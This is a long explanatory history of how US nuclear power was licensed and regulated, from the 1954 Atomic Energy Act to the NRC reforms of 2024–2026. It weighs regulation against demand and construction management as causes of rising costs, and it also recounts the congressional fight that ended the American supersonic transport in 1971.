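A country needed more than information to build a bomb. Groves told the Senate in 1945 that the hardest part had been obtaining the uranium or plutonium. If he was right, the government's ownership of materials and large plants did more than born secrecy to keep private Americans from making a bomb. Neither measure could stop a foreign government that had its own uranium, scientists and factories.

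## How was private nuclear power licensed, and did regulation halt its growth?

The 1946 monopoly had kept American utilities out of nuclear power. By 1953 AEC commissioner Thomas Murray was warning of a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union. Walker and Wellock found that forecasts of electricity demand gave no immediate reason to build reactors. Officials hurried because they cared about national prestige and wanted to show that the science behind the hydrogen bomb had a peaceful use.

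Congress argued mostly about who should own the plants. Republicans and industry wanted private ownership and access to secret data with peaceful uses. According to *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986), Democrats feared giving away technology that the public had paid for, and wanted a strong government reactor programme. Private ownership won after one of the longest filibusters in the Senate's history, and President Eisenhower signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 30, 1954. The act required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage a nuclear industry and to protect the public from radiation.

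Utilities were interested but cautious. In January 1955 the AEC offered them research in its own laboratories, money towards their own research and seven years' free use of government fuel. Five companies or groups had announced plans by August. Many Democrats thought this was too slow, and in 1956 a bill that would have ordered the AEC to build six pilot plants narrowly failed. The AEC wanted private industry to build the plants, so it badly needed private reactors under construction.

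### Two licences for each reactor

A company that wanted to build a reactor went through these steps:

1. It sent the AEC a description of the site, the design, the safety features and the operating plan.
2. The AEC's regulatory staff reviewed the application. A panel of part-time outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, made a separate review.
3. The commissioners granted a construction permit if they had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run at that site without undue risk to the public. The design did not have to be final.
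4. The company built the plant and settled the remaining safety questions as it went.
5. If the finished plant met the AEC's requirements, the company received a licence to load fuel and operate.

Reactor designs differed too much for a single standard like the one for steamboat boilers, so the AEC judged each case separately. The advisory committee's chairman told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". Licensing in two steps let construction start early, but a company could spend most of its money before it knew exactly what the AEC would require.

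The first serious test came in January 1956, when a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The advisory committee reported that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. While the application was under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC refused to give Michigan's governor the committee's report, and in August it voted three to one to grant the permit, adding the word "conditional". Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily do this, but said waiting might delay a very important programme.

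The advisory committee had reason to worry. In October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked coolant in the finished reactor and some of the fuel melted, though there was no dangerous release of radioactivity.

### Insurance and fuel

Private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, far more than they offered any other industry, but a bad accident could cost much more. General Electric threatened to stop work on the Dresden plant near Chicago unless Congress helped. The Price-Anderson Act of August 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability for an accident at the combined $560 million. Any further compensation for victims would depend on Congress voting more money. Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily, to avoid an open-ended commitment to the industry. An AEC study published that March had estimated worst-case property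 damage at about $7 billion, of which $560 million would have covered about 8 percent.

Anderson also used the bill to reform licensing. The bill made the advisory committee permanent, required the AEC to publish the committee's reports on licence applications, and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because it wanted the insurance.

AIER (2026), a free-market research institute, proposes repealing Price-Anderson and leaving safety and insurance to the market. A company that had to insure its full risk would have a stronger reason to build safely. But steamboat insurers responded to boiler explosions by refusing to cover them, and in 1957 full liability would probably have meant no private reactors. From 1975 Congress gradually replaced the government's share of the coverage with a charge that all reactor owners would pay after an accident,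 while keeping a cap on liability.

According to *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*, companies could use fissionable material under the 1954 Act, but the AEC owned it until Congress changed the law in 1964. Utilities could then buy uranium themselves and, from 1969, pay the AEC to enrich it.

### An agency that promoted what it regulated

The AEC took safety seriously, but it worried more that there would be no industry to regulate. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby feared that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The conflict between these two concerns mattered less while there were few reactors, and by 1962 the country had only six sizeable ones in operation.

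In 1963, General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, or about $128 per kilowatt of capacity. Westinghouse made similar offers. Both companies lost heavily on these contracts but persuaded utilities that nuclear power could compete with coal. Utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967.

The new reactors were also much bigger. Before Oyster Creek started up in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors, although nobody had experience operating reactors above about 200 megawatts. The AEC's regulatory staff grew by about half between 1965 and 1970 while its caseload grew by about 600 percent, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months.

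Larger reactors created a new safety problem. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and if a large reactor lost its cooling water, the melting fuel might break through the containment building. From 1967 the AEC therefore depended on emergency cooling systems to prevent a meltdown. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90 percent of the water escaped through the same break that had drained the model.

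The model differed in many ways from a real reactor, so the result did not prove that the systems would fail. The AEC's response did more damage than the test. It tried to keep the results from the public and even from its oversight committee in Congress while it rushed out interim rules. It had also been moving money from safety research on existing reactors to the breeder programme. Hearings on emergency cooling eventually took 135 days and exposed disagreements among the AEC's own experts.

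### Calvert Cliffs and the end of the AEC

The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from January 1970, required federal agencies to consider how their decisions affected the environment. The AEC feared more delays and did as little as it could to comply. It planned to rely on other agencies' assessments and to discuss environmental questions at a licensing hearing only if somebody raised them, and not before March 1971.

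Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay, took the AEC to court. On July 23, 1971, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's reading of the law "makes a mockery of the Act". The court required the AEC to weigh environmental costs and benefits itself in every case, including uncontested cases and plants already under construction.

James Schlesinger, who became chairman the next month, decided not to appeal. In October he told the industry that the AEC would no longer fight the industry's political and commercial battles and would act as a referee. By then the AEC had lost much public trust, and critics compared it to a fox guarding a henhouse.

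The split that followed suited the industry's supporters as well as its critics. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could license plants faster. President Ford signed the resulting Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). In January 1975 the NRC took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, later part of the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion.

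### When did utilities stop ordering reactors?

If regulation stopped nuclear power, orders should have fallen as the rules tightened. The government's Energy Information Administration counted orders and cancellations in its *Annual Energy Review*. Its totals differ slightly from Walker and Wellock's, so the larger figures here are rounded.

| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
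| 1965–1969 | about 80 | almost none |
| 1970–1974 | about 140 | about 15 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | about 35 |
| 1979–1984 | 0 | about 60 |

Reactor orders peaked in 1972–1974, just after the Calvert Cliffs ruling and despite longer waits for permits. They collapsed in 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, so neither that accident nor the rules that followed can explain the collapse.

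Slower growth in electricity demand explains the halt in nuclear growth much better than regulation does. For years electricity use had doubled about every decade, so a utility ordering a plant in 1973 could reasonably plan for twice the demand by 1983. But demand grew by only about a quarter over those ten years. Utilities cancelled or postponed coal plants too, which they would have had little reason to do if nuclear regulation had been their main problem.

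At Three Mile Island, on March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for almost a year. It then required better training for operators, at least two resident inspectors at each site, and evacuation plans for everyone within ten miles.

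These rules made it harder to finish a plant, but the NRC did not refuse to license new ones. It granted full-power licences to more than 40 reactors in the nine years or so from August 1980. Shoreham, on Long Island, is the best-known case of a finished plant that never went into commercial service, and the main obstacle there was New York State. The NRC granted a low-power licence, but the state refused to take part in evacuation planning because it believed the island could not be evacuated in time.

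### Why did costs rise?

Regulation could still have halted nuclear power's growth by making it too expensive. In *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), the Congressional Budget Office compared utilities' original cost estimates for 75 reactors with the actual costs. The figures are in inflation-adjusted dollars per kilowatt of capacity and exclude interest.

| Construction began | Reactors | Estimated cost | Actual cost |
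|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–1967 | 11 | 612 | 1,279 |
| 1968–1969 | 26 | 741 | 2,180 |
| 1970–1971 | 12 | 829 | 2,889 |
| 1972–1973 | 7 | 1,220 | 3,882 |
| 1974–1975 | 14 | 1,263 | 4,817 |
| 1976–1977 | 5 | 1,630 | 4,377 |

Even the earliest group of reactors cost twice as much as the utilities had expected. The next group cost 70 percent more than the first, and companies finished most of those reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. So costs were rising well before the accident, but many of the later reactors were still under construction when it happened, and some of their extra cost came from changes the NRC ordered afterwards. Reactors completed before the accident typically took five to seven years to build, while many of those completed in the 1980s took more than ten.

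The best attempt to break down the cost increase is *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), by Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They used detailed cost accounts for American plants to trace which items became more expensive. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as engineering services and supervising workers, rather than from reactor hardware. The cost of a containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of this. Workers at recent plants were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had assumed.

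This is evidence against blaming safety rules for everything, but regulation can still cause soft costs. If the NRC changes a requirement halfway through construction, engineers have to redraw the plans while supervisors keep idle crews on site. The accounts record the extra hours but not always the reason for them. Peter Van Doren and a co-author at the Cato Institute, which generally favours less regulation, reviewed the research in 2022. They concluded that heavy regulation and ineffective construction management both mattered, but that nobody had conclusively estimated the share of each.

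Interest makes the shares even harder to separate. If a company spends money evenly over a construction period of T years and borrows at an annual rate r, then

total cost with interest ÷ construction cost = (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ rT

Interest at 5 percent adds about 14 percent to the cost of a project built over five years. Raising the rate to 12 percent, a plausible figure for the early 1980s, increases that to 37 percent, as does stretching construction to 12 years at the old rate. Making both changes increases it to 124 percent, far more than the two effects added together. A delay that was tolerable in 1968 could therefore ruin a project in 1981, and it makes little sense to attribute the whole amount to either the regulator or the bond market.

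The growth in reactor size also makes it hard to separate the effects of regulation from those of the industry's own choices. Some new rules dealt with hazards that existed only because manufacturers had moved so quickly to very large designs. A slower increase would probably have meant fewer expensive changes during construction.

In 1989 the NRC introduced a combined licence, which lets a company settle most safety questions before construction and removes the separate application for an operating licence. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia received one for two new reactors in 2012. A former director of the project, writing in the Washington Examiner, reported that the reactors cost $35 billion instead of the planned $14 billion and took seven years longer than scheduled. Builders had started with incomplete detailed designs, and suppliers delivered faulty prefabricated sections.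 The NRC's requirements added work, but the older two-step licensing process, which these reactors did not go through, cannot explain the delay and extra cost.

### South Korea and France

Other countries show that costs did not have to rise so much. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, more than half of all reactors built worldwide. They found that costs rose much less in most countries than in the United States, and fell in South Korea. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, concludes from such comparisons that the American increase resulted from policy choices.

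That is right if "policy" includes how a country organises its industry. South Korea had one state-controlled utility that built the same few designs repeatedly, often several on one site, with many of the same suppliers. In the United States, dozens of utilities ordered one or two reactors each, often with custom designs, so crews and managers learned much less from one project to the next. The comparison shows that high costs are avoidable, but not that looser safety rules would avoid them.

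The Korean figures also need some caution because they came from the industry, were not independently audited, and leave out interest. In 2013 South Korea discovered that suppliers had sold its nuclear plants counterfeit parts, which suggests that not all of the savings came from good management.

France also had a state utility and standard designs, but its costs still rose. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, cites a 2017 study by Peter Lang in which costs in France and the United States fell until about 1970 as companies gained experience, then rose, much more gradually in France. Standardisation evidently slowed the increase but did not stop it.

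### AI Impacts' estimate of what was lost

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, wanted examples of people turning down a profitable technology because it might harm others. Its *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) treats American nuclear power as a valuable technology that the country largely gave up. Jeffrey Heninger, the paper's main author, argues that increasingly strict rules, especially changes during construction, made new plants too expensive to build, and that the anti-nuclear movement never defeated nuclear power nationally.

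His main evidence is that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Most readers would assume the ninefold increase is adjusted for inflation, but he does not say so, and it probably is not. In the Congressional Budget Office's figures, the real cost rose by a factor of 3.4 between the first and last groups. General prices nearly tripled between 1970 and 1985, and multiplying the two gives a little over nine. Korzekwa goes further and attributes a tenfold increase to safety oversight, but the evidence on demand, interest and management does not support that.

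Heninger also estimates what the country lost. Americans use about 4,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. He supposes that under better regulation nuclear power would cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal, and that it replaced coal for a fifth of the supply:

800 million megawatt-hours × $20 = $16 billion a year

He also estimates from published death rates that this would prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year from air pollution. Replacing natural gas would prevent about 2,000 and save almost no money.

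The health benefit is the stronger part of the estimate, because the gap between coal and nuclear power is so large that even big errors would not close it. The financial saving is much more doubtful. Heninger starts from a nuclear cost of $150 per megawatt-hour, assumes that construction accounts for 80 percent of this, and cuts construction costs to a quarter, as in South Korea, which brings the total to $60. New NRC rules alone could not achieve that, since they would not give American builders the experience of Korean builders or a single national customer.

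Korzekwa offers a convincing reason why a regulator might still be too cautious. The public blames officials for approving something that goes wrong, but rarely for the benefits lost when they delay or refuse. This explanation fits the NRC after 1975 better than the AEC, which also promoted nuclear power and so had a strong reason to approve reactors.

### Reform from 2024 to 2026

The NRC had one large chance to license new plants before the present reforms. The energy policy group EIRP (2026) notes that Congress raised the agency's budget by two-thirds in the 2000s because it expected many applications. The expected nuclear revival did not happen, because cheap natural gas and flat demand for electricity made most of the proposed plants unattractive.

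Demand is now rising again, partly because of data centres for AI. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with support from both parties, cutting the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay and directing the NRC to avoid unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear energy. President Trump went much further on May 23, 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide on any new reactor within 18 months. In 1970 the AEC took about that long for a construction permit alone.

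Most of the resulting rules appeared in the second half of 2026:

- In early July the NRC had a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing out for comment. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, thought it might be the most consequential in a generation.
- In September it proposed changes to its licensing and oversight rules that would also give existing plants more flexibility, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* and the NRC's own summary on Newsroom America.
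- On October 30 it finalised three tracks for contested licensing hearings. The Newsroom America notice gives a target of about a year for most cases and six months for the simplest.
- On November 12 it narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to new designs and important safety questions, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reported. This is the committee whose warning the AEC overrode in 1956.

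The most disputed proposal, which the NRC made in July, would drop the requirement that plants keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Plants would still have to keep doses below the legal limits, with stricter precautions as a worker's dose approaches them. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, quoted the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity". Nieh expected little change at existing plants but thought that companies designing small reactors could move faster.

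ALARA is based on the assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk of cancer, in proportion to its size. Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that researchers find this very hard to check at low doses, where they cannot easily tell radiation-induced cancers from others. Plants have generally stayed far below the limits. In 1968, before ALARA became a rule, most released less than 3 percent of the radioactivity the AEC allowed in liquids and less than 1 percent of what it allowed in gases. This supports Nieh's expectation about ordinary operation. It also means doses could rise many times over without breaking any limit, and new designs have no record of low releases.

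The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, objects that the government is weakening nuclear safety to power AI. Its main report, *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), predates these NRC proposals. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that officials are discarding ALARA and the model behind it without a tested replacement, and that claims about an AI race are eroding regulators' independence. They also see a conflict of interest when AI companies invest in the firms that will build their reactors. The institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* asks federal policymakers to refuse any rapid expansion for AI companies.

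Guerra and Khlaaf's best argument is about timing. They report that AI companies want between 5 and 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028, but a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. Even a very lenient regulator could not close that gap, so the public would bear any added risk well before AI companies received much of the electricity. This weakens the case for rushing reactor approvals for the sake of AI, but rules that do little for safety would still be worth removing, whoever used the power.

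Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues find in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, a report for EIRP, that the current reforms are making the NRC more efficient. But they warn that careless changes could undermine its independence and the public's confidence in it, both of which the industry has needed in order to grow.

The first major reactor rule that the NRC completed under the order, on October 22, lets companies support a commercial application with test results from demonstration reactors run by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. This affects the NRC's independence because the Department of Energy inherited the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power, so the regulator will again rely partly on the promoter's evidence. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), the NRC will still make its own safety evaluation, and applicants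 must identify any difference in design, site or hazards between the demonstration reactor and the one they want to build.

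## Why did Congress stop the supersonic transport in 1971?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had much the same conflict of interest as the AEC. From 1963 it ran the American supersonic transport (SST) project and also set the noise rules the aircraft would have to meet. But the SST depended on funding that Congress voted on regularly, so Congress could stop it without creating a regulator or deciding how much risk was acceptable.

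### A reply to Concorde

President Kennedy announced the supersonic transport (SST) project in June 1963, the day after the airline Pan American ordered Concordes (Bell, 1974, *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*). He wanted American companies to keep their dominance of the market for long-distance airliners. The economic case was weak from the start. *The Supersonic Transport*, a history of scientists' part in the dispute, recounts that Kennedy's proposal to Congress used market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, even though the institute had concluded that "there is no economic justification for an SST program".

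Kennedy's proposal listed the possible reasons to redirect or end the project: technical problems that engineers could not solve, poor economics, and sonic booms that disturbed the public too much. It also set design targets, which Boeing's aircraft soon outgrew.

| | Kennedy's targets, 1963 | The design by 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 350,000 pounds | 750,000 pounds, as heavy as a Boeing 747 |
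| Sonic boom while accelerating | Under 2 pounds per square foot | 3.5 pounds per square foot |
| Sonic boom while cruising | Under 1.5 pounds per square foot | 2 pounds per square foot |
| Engine noise | No greater than existing international jets | Far greater, to the side of the runway |

Boeing had won the design competition in 1966 with pivoting wings that spread out for landing and folded back for fast flight. The machinery proved too heavy, and Boeing gave up the idea in 1968. The FAA then had to choose between a plane of the original size that would cost more to run, a bigger plane with a stronger sonic boom, and cancellation. It chose the bigger plane. An official had described the agency's priorities to the *New York Times* in 1966: "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom." The FAA also preferred a General Electric engine to a quieter one from Pratt and Whitney.

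In the House debate of March 18, 1971, printed in the Congressional Record (1971), Representative Thomas Railsback put the federal share of the cost of building two prototypes at 85 percent, although the totals he gave, $1.3 billion out of $1.8 billion, imply about 72 percent. The government was to get its money back through a royalty of about $4 million on each plane sold:

300 planes × $4 million = $1.2 billion

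Supporters expected a further $1 billion in interest by the 500th sale. Even with that interest, if the government spent its average dollar in 1969 and received its average royalty in 1984, getting back $2.2 billion on $1.3 billion would have been a return of about 3.5 percent a year, well below what the Treasury was paying to borrow. Airlines had ordered only 122 planes and could still back out. Representative Jack Brooks, who had studied the contract, warned in the Congressional Record for March 17 that the royalties would repay the public only if the plane met certain specifications, such as titanium construction and a cruising speed of at least 2.2 times the speed of sound.

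### Sonic booms over Oklahoma City

When an aircraft flies faster than sound, the pressure waves it makes cannot get ahead of it. They pile up into a shock wave that spreads out behind the plane like the bow wave of a boat, and people on the ground hear a boom when the shock wave reaches them. The shock wave follows the plane for as long as it stays supersonic, not just at the moment it passes the speed of sound, so everyone in a strip tens of miles wide along the route hears the boom.

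Engineers measure a sonic boom by its overpressure, the sudden rise above normal air pressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). Normal pressure at sea level is about 2,100 psf, so a boom of 2 psf raises it by only about 0.1%, but the rise is abrupt enough to startle people and sometimes break windows. Kennedy's proposal predicted that the public would accept 1 psf and that there would be "some scattered public reaction" at 1.5 psf. It compared 2.5 psf to thunder or an explosion at close range.

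In 1964 the FAA tested sonic booms on the 300,000 people of Oklahoma City. Aircraft produced booms over the city eight times a day for five months, about 1,200 in all, with an average overpressure of 1.3 pounds per square foot. More than 15,000 people complained. Almost 5,000 filed claims for broken glass and plaster, and they eventually received a total of $218,000. In a poll at the end of the test, 73 percent of residents said they could learn to live with booms of that strength.

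Supporters of the SST could cite the large majority, but the other 27 percent would come to about 80,000 people in a single city. The test booms were weaker than those of the aircraft the FAA later chose, which would have produced booms of 2 psf when cruising and 3.5 psf when accelerating. Residents also knew the test would end, which may have made them more patient.

The FAA still assumed in many of its market forecasts that the SST would fly supersonically over land. General Jewell Maxwell, who directed the project, said in 1968 that people would come to accept the sonic boom as they had accepted the drawbacks of other advances in transport.

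### Shurcliff, Proxmire and the Garwin review

The first organised opposition came from William Shurcliff, who helped run an electron accelerator in Cambridge, Massachusetts. After reading an article by Bo Lundberg, a Swedish aeronautical expert, he founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in March 1967 with John Edsall, a Harvard biologist. Shurcliff ran the league from home in his spare time and sent newsletters to some 4,000 members. His press releases went to about 200 newspapers, which reprinted his maps of the "bang zones" under likely routes. The public bought more than 100,000 copies of his handbook on the SST, and he bought 10,000 more to send to members of Congress, airline officials and others.

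*The Supersonic Transport* credits Shurcliff more than anyone else with making supersonic flights over the United States impossible. It is plainly sympathetic to the plane's opponents, but Shurcliff did start opposing the plane before there was any other group to join.

Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin was the leading opponent in Congress, and for years he lost badly. After a 1967 vote, Senator Warren Magnuson of Washington, Boeing's home state, boasted that he could have taken half of Proxmire's nineteen votes if he had needed them.

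President Nixon ordered two reviews when he took office in 1969. One was by a committee of senior officials, whose panels reported within about a month:

- The economics panel found "a large element of doubt" about whether the SST could compete with ordinary jets.
- The environment panel concluded that a very high percentage of the people affected would find the booms intolerable.
- The panel on trade thought that the threat from Concorde was not materialising. It expected an American SST to worsen the balance of payments, because faster flights would encourage Americans to travel and spend money abroad.

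Richard Garwin, a physicist on the President's Science Advisory Committee, led the other review, in which outside technical experts recommended ending the development contracts and withdrawing government support from the prototypes. In September 1969, about six months after receiving both reports, Nixon announced that the project would continue because he wanted the country to keep leading the world in air transport. His one concession was a promise that the SST would not fly supersonically over the United States. That promise became a binding rule only after Congress had ended the project.

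The administration tried to keep both reviews confidential. Representative Henry Reuss of Wisconsin obtained the officials' papers before that year's votes on the SST. The Garwin report stayed secret until after Congress stopped the project. Members of Congress and environmentalists forced its release, and the *Congressional Record* printed it later in 1971.

Keeping the report secret helped the SST less than the administration must have hoped, because Garwin was still free to speak. Congressional committees invited him to testify in 1970, after Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, mentioned the report in public. Garwin described how the FAA had relaxed its specifications each time Boeing failed to meet them. He also wrote to newspapers, appeared on television and visited individual members of Congress who supported the plane.

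In March 1969 DuBridge, the President's science adviser, advised the government not to subsidise a device with "neither commercial attractiveness nor public acceptance". A year later Proxmire asked the members of the officials' committee whether they had changed their minds, and only DuBridge had. He explained to one congressman that he was a soldier and that the President had decided. Anyone in Congress who relied on DuBridge alone would have learned the President's policy but not what the experts thought of the aircraft.

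### The arguments in March 1971

Supporters were asking for enough money to finish the two prototypes and fly them for 100 hours. They said that Congress could decide about production afterwards, and they leaned heavily on the $860 million or so that the government had already spent. According to Representative William Cotter of Connecticut, finishing the work would take another $478 million. Cancelling it would cost $178 million by the Department of Transportation's estimate and $97 million by the opponents'. Since the $860 million was gone either way, the real price of finishing was the difference:

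$478 million − $178 million = $300 million

$478 million − $97 million = $381 million

Sidney Yates of Illinois, who led the opposition in the House, answered that a production model would need another $3 billion to $4 billion. He did not believe Boeing could raise it, and expected supporters to come back after the test flights and say the country had spent too much to stop. Gerald Ford, the House Republican leader, had letters from bankers who said private investors would pay for production. Some Republicans thought that if this was true, private investors could pay for the prototypes too.

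There was good reason to doubt that airlines would make money with the plane. It would burn about twice as much fuel per seat-mile as a 747, and tickets would cost more than first class. Cotter had called airlines and learned that 747s were leaving New York for London with almost 100 empty seats. Opponents approached sixteen prominent economists, and fifteen published statements against the project. They included Milton Friedman and John Kenneth Galbraith, who usually disagreed about economic policy.

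Jobs were a more effective argument for the SST, because the aerospace industry was in a slump. Ford told members that a vote against the plane would lead to 13,000 layoffs and eventually the loss of 150,000 jobs. Most of those 150,000 jobs depended on the plane reaching full production in 1978, which required selling several hundred aircraft. Opponents replied that the government would create as many jobs by spending the same money on health or public transport. Hale Boggs, the Democratic leader and a supporter of the SST, also disliked Ford's argument. He said that the project had to be justified as a scientific advance.

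Boggs and others worried more about national standing. George Mahon of Texas predicted that Soviet leaders would say America had lost the spirit that made it great, and Ford called the vote a test of whether Congress was "a man or a mouse". They warned that American airlines would have to buy foreign supersonic planes. Yates pointed out that no other country had bought the Soviet plane, and that the companies building Concorde would soon meet to decide whether to continue production.

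On noise, much of the argument had moved from booms to airports. Garwin had told Congress that the SST would make as much noise at take-off as 50 jumbo jets. He was comparing 125 perceived-noise decibels, a scale adjusted for how annoying a sound is, with the 108 allowed for new subsonic jets. Every 10 decibels means ten times the sound power, so:

10^((125 − 108) ÷ 10) ≈ 50

The arithmetic is correct but makes the SST seem louder than it would have sounded. People generally hear an increase of 10 decibels as about twice as loud, so an increase of 17 would seem a little more than three times as loud, which is still a lot for anyone living near a runway. By March 1971 General Electric had designed a modified engine to meet the 108-decibel limit. But the prototypes would not have used that engine, and some people feared that its extra weight would reduce the number of passengers the plane could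 carry.

The effect on the upper atmosphere was the least certain issue. An SST would cruise in the stratosphere, where exhaust can remain for years. Russell Train, the chairman of Nixon's own Council on Environmental Quality, told Proxmire's committee in May 1970 that a fleet of 500 supersonic airliners might raise the amount of water there by 50 to 100 percent. He thought this could warm the ground and destroy some of the ozone that blocks ultraviolet radiation. William Kellogg of the National Center for Atmospheric Research expected an ozone loss of only 1 or 2 percent, with a trivial effect at ground level. The scientist in charge of the government's study was 95 percent sure that a fleet would be safe, but Yates complained that the scientist had reached this conclusion before doing the research.

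Both sides said foolish things about the SST's environmental risks. Don Edwards of California warned of "a new ice age", citing a study organised by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that compared the possible effect of 500 SSTs with the 1963 eruption of Mount Agung in Bali, which had not caused an ice age. Boggs dismissed a warning about skin cancer in that morning's *New York Times* because one of the scientists behind it had allegedly once linked a power failure to flying saucers. The allegation had no bearing on the chemistry, which researchers were still working out after the vote.

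Hardly anyone claimed that two prototypes would harm the atmosphere. Supporters argued for building them for this reason, and to find out more. Yates replied that witnesses had said the atmospheric and noise research could be done without the prototypes.

### The votes

The project had a comfortable majority in Congress until the end of 1969 and lost it within a year. Most of the tallies below come from Voteview, a database of congressional votes.

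| Date | Chamber | Proposal | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 17, 1969 | Senate | Remove money for the SST | Rejected, 22–58 | Voteview |
| May 1970 | House | Approve money for the SST | Passed, 176–172 | *The Supersonic Transport* |
| December 3, 1970 | Senate | Remove $289.9 million | Passed, 52–41 | Voteview |
| March 18, 1971 | House, as Committee of the Whole | Remove the money | Passed, 217–204 | Congressional Record |
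| March 18, 1971 | Full House | Remove the money | Passed, 216–203 | Congressional Record |
| March 24, 1971 | Senate | Restore the money | Rejected, 46–51 | Voteview |
| May 12, 1971 | House | Resume funding | Passed, 201–195 | Voteview |
| May 19, 1971 | Senate | Remove $85.3 million for resuming work | Passed, 58–37 | Voteview |

After the Senate's vote in December 1970, the two houses compromised by funding the SST until the end of March and agreeing to hold a separate vote on it before then.

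Accounts of March 18 give different majorities partly because the House voted twice on Yates's amendment. Members first approved it by 217 to 204 in the Committee of the Whole, which the entire House uses to debate and amend bills. The full House then confirmed it by 216 to 203, with one member voting "present", according to the bound *Congressional Record*. The Record's two lists of names are consistent with both totals, so 216 to 203 is the correct figure for the House's final decision. Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 15* has 215 to 204, taken from the daily edition. One member moving from no to yes would produce that difference, and James Scheuer of New York did change his vote in that way. The 218 to 204 in The Harvard Crimson's *House Votes Down SST, 218-204* matches neither vote.

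NZPA-Reuter's *Senate to vote on S.S.T* reported that the Senate Appropriations Committee then voted 17 to 5 to continue the project, which sent the question to the full Senate. Nixon reportedly telephoned undecided senators up to the last moment. According to Time's *How the SST Died*, he failed to win over two Republicans, John Sherman Cooper and Margaret Chase Smith. Hubert Humphrey, a Democrat, also voted no, although he owed a great deal to the labour unions, which wanted the plane.

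In May the House voted by a six-vote margin to revive the project, but the Senate rejected the revival by a much larger margin than in March. Senators then agreed by 92 to 3 to compensate the manufacturers and airlines that had invested in the project, according to Press' *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971). In July the House approved money to terminate the project by 307 to 99, according to Voteview.

Congress took quite limited action in March. The House struck one section from a temporary spending resolution, and the Senate declined to restore the money. The section would have let the government continue the project after March 30 at an annual rate of up to $289,965,000. The League of Conservation Voters' *SST* puts the amount at stake in the Senate at $134 million, for the two prototypes. Another section of the House's resolution barred spending on commercial production of a supersonic airliner, but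 only from that resolution's funds.

Congress left Boeing free to use private money and airlines free to buy Concordes, and it set no limit on booms or engine noise. Federal research on noise and the atmosphere continued under separate budgets. The administration also hinted at ways to continue the American SST. The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST* lists these as a search for private capital, government-guaranteed loans or a semi-public corporation like the one that ran communications satellites.

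### Which arguments moved votes?

Expert criticism alone did not persuade enough senators. The officials' damaging review was already public when Proxmire got only 22 votes against the plane in December 1969. He got 52 a year later, after an election campaign in which environmental groups made the SST an issue in many states. Some senators who had voted for the plane promised to change sides after their opponents used it against them. One of Magnuson's aides said afterwards that trading votes and pressuring colleagues worked only while the public was not paying attention.

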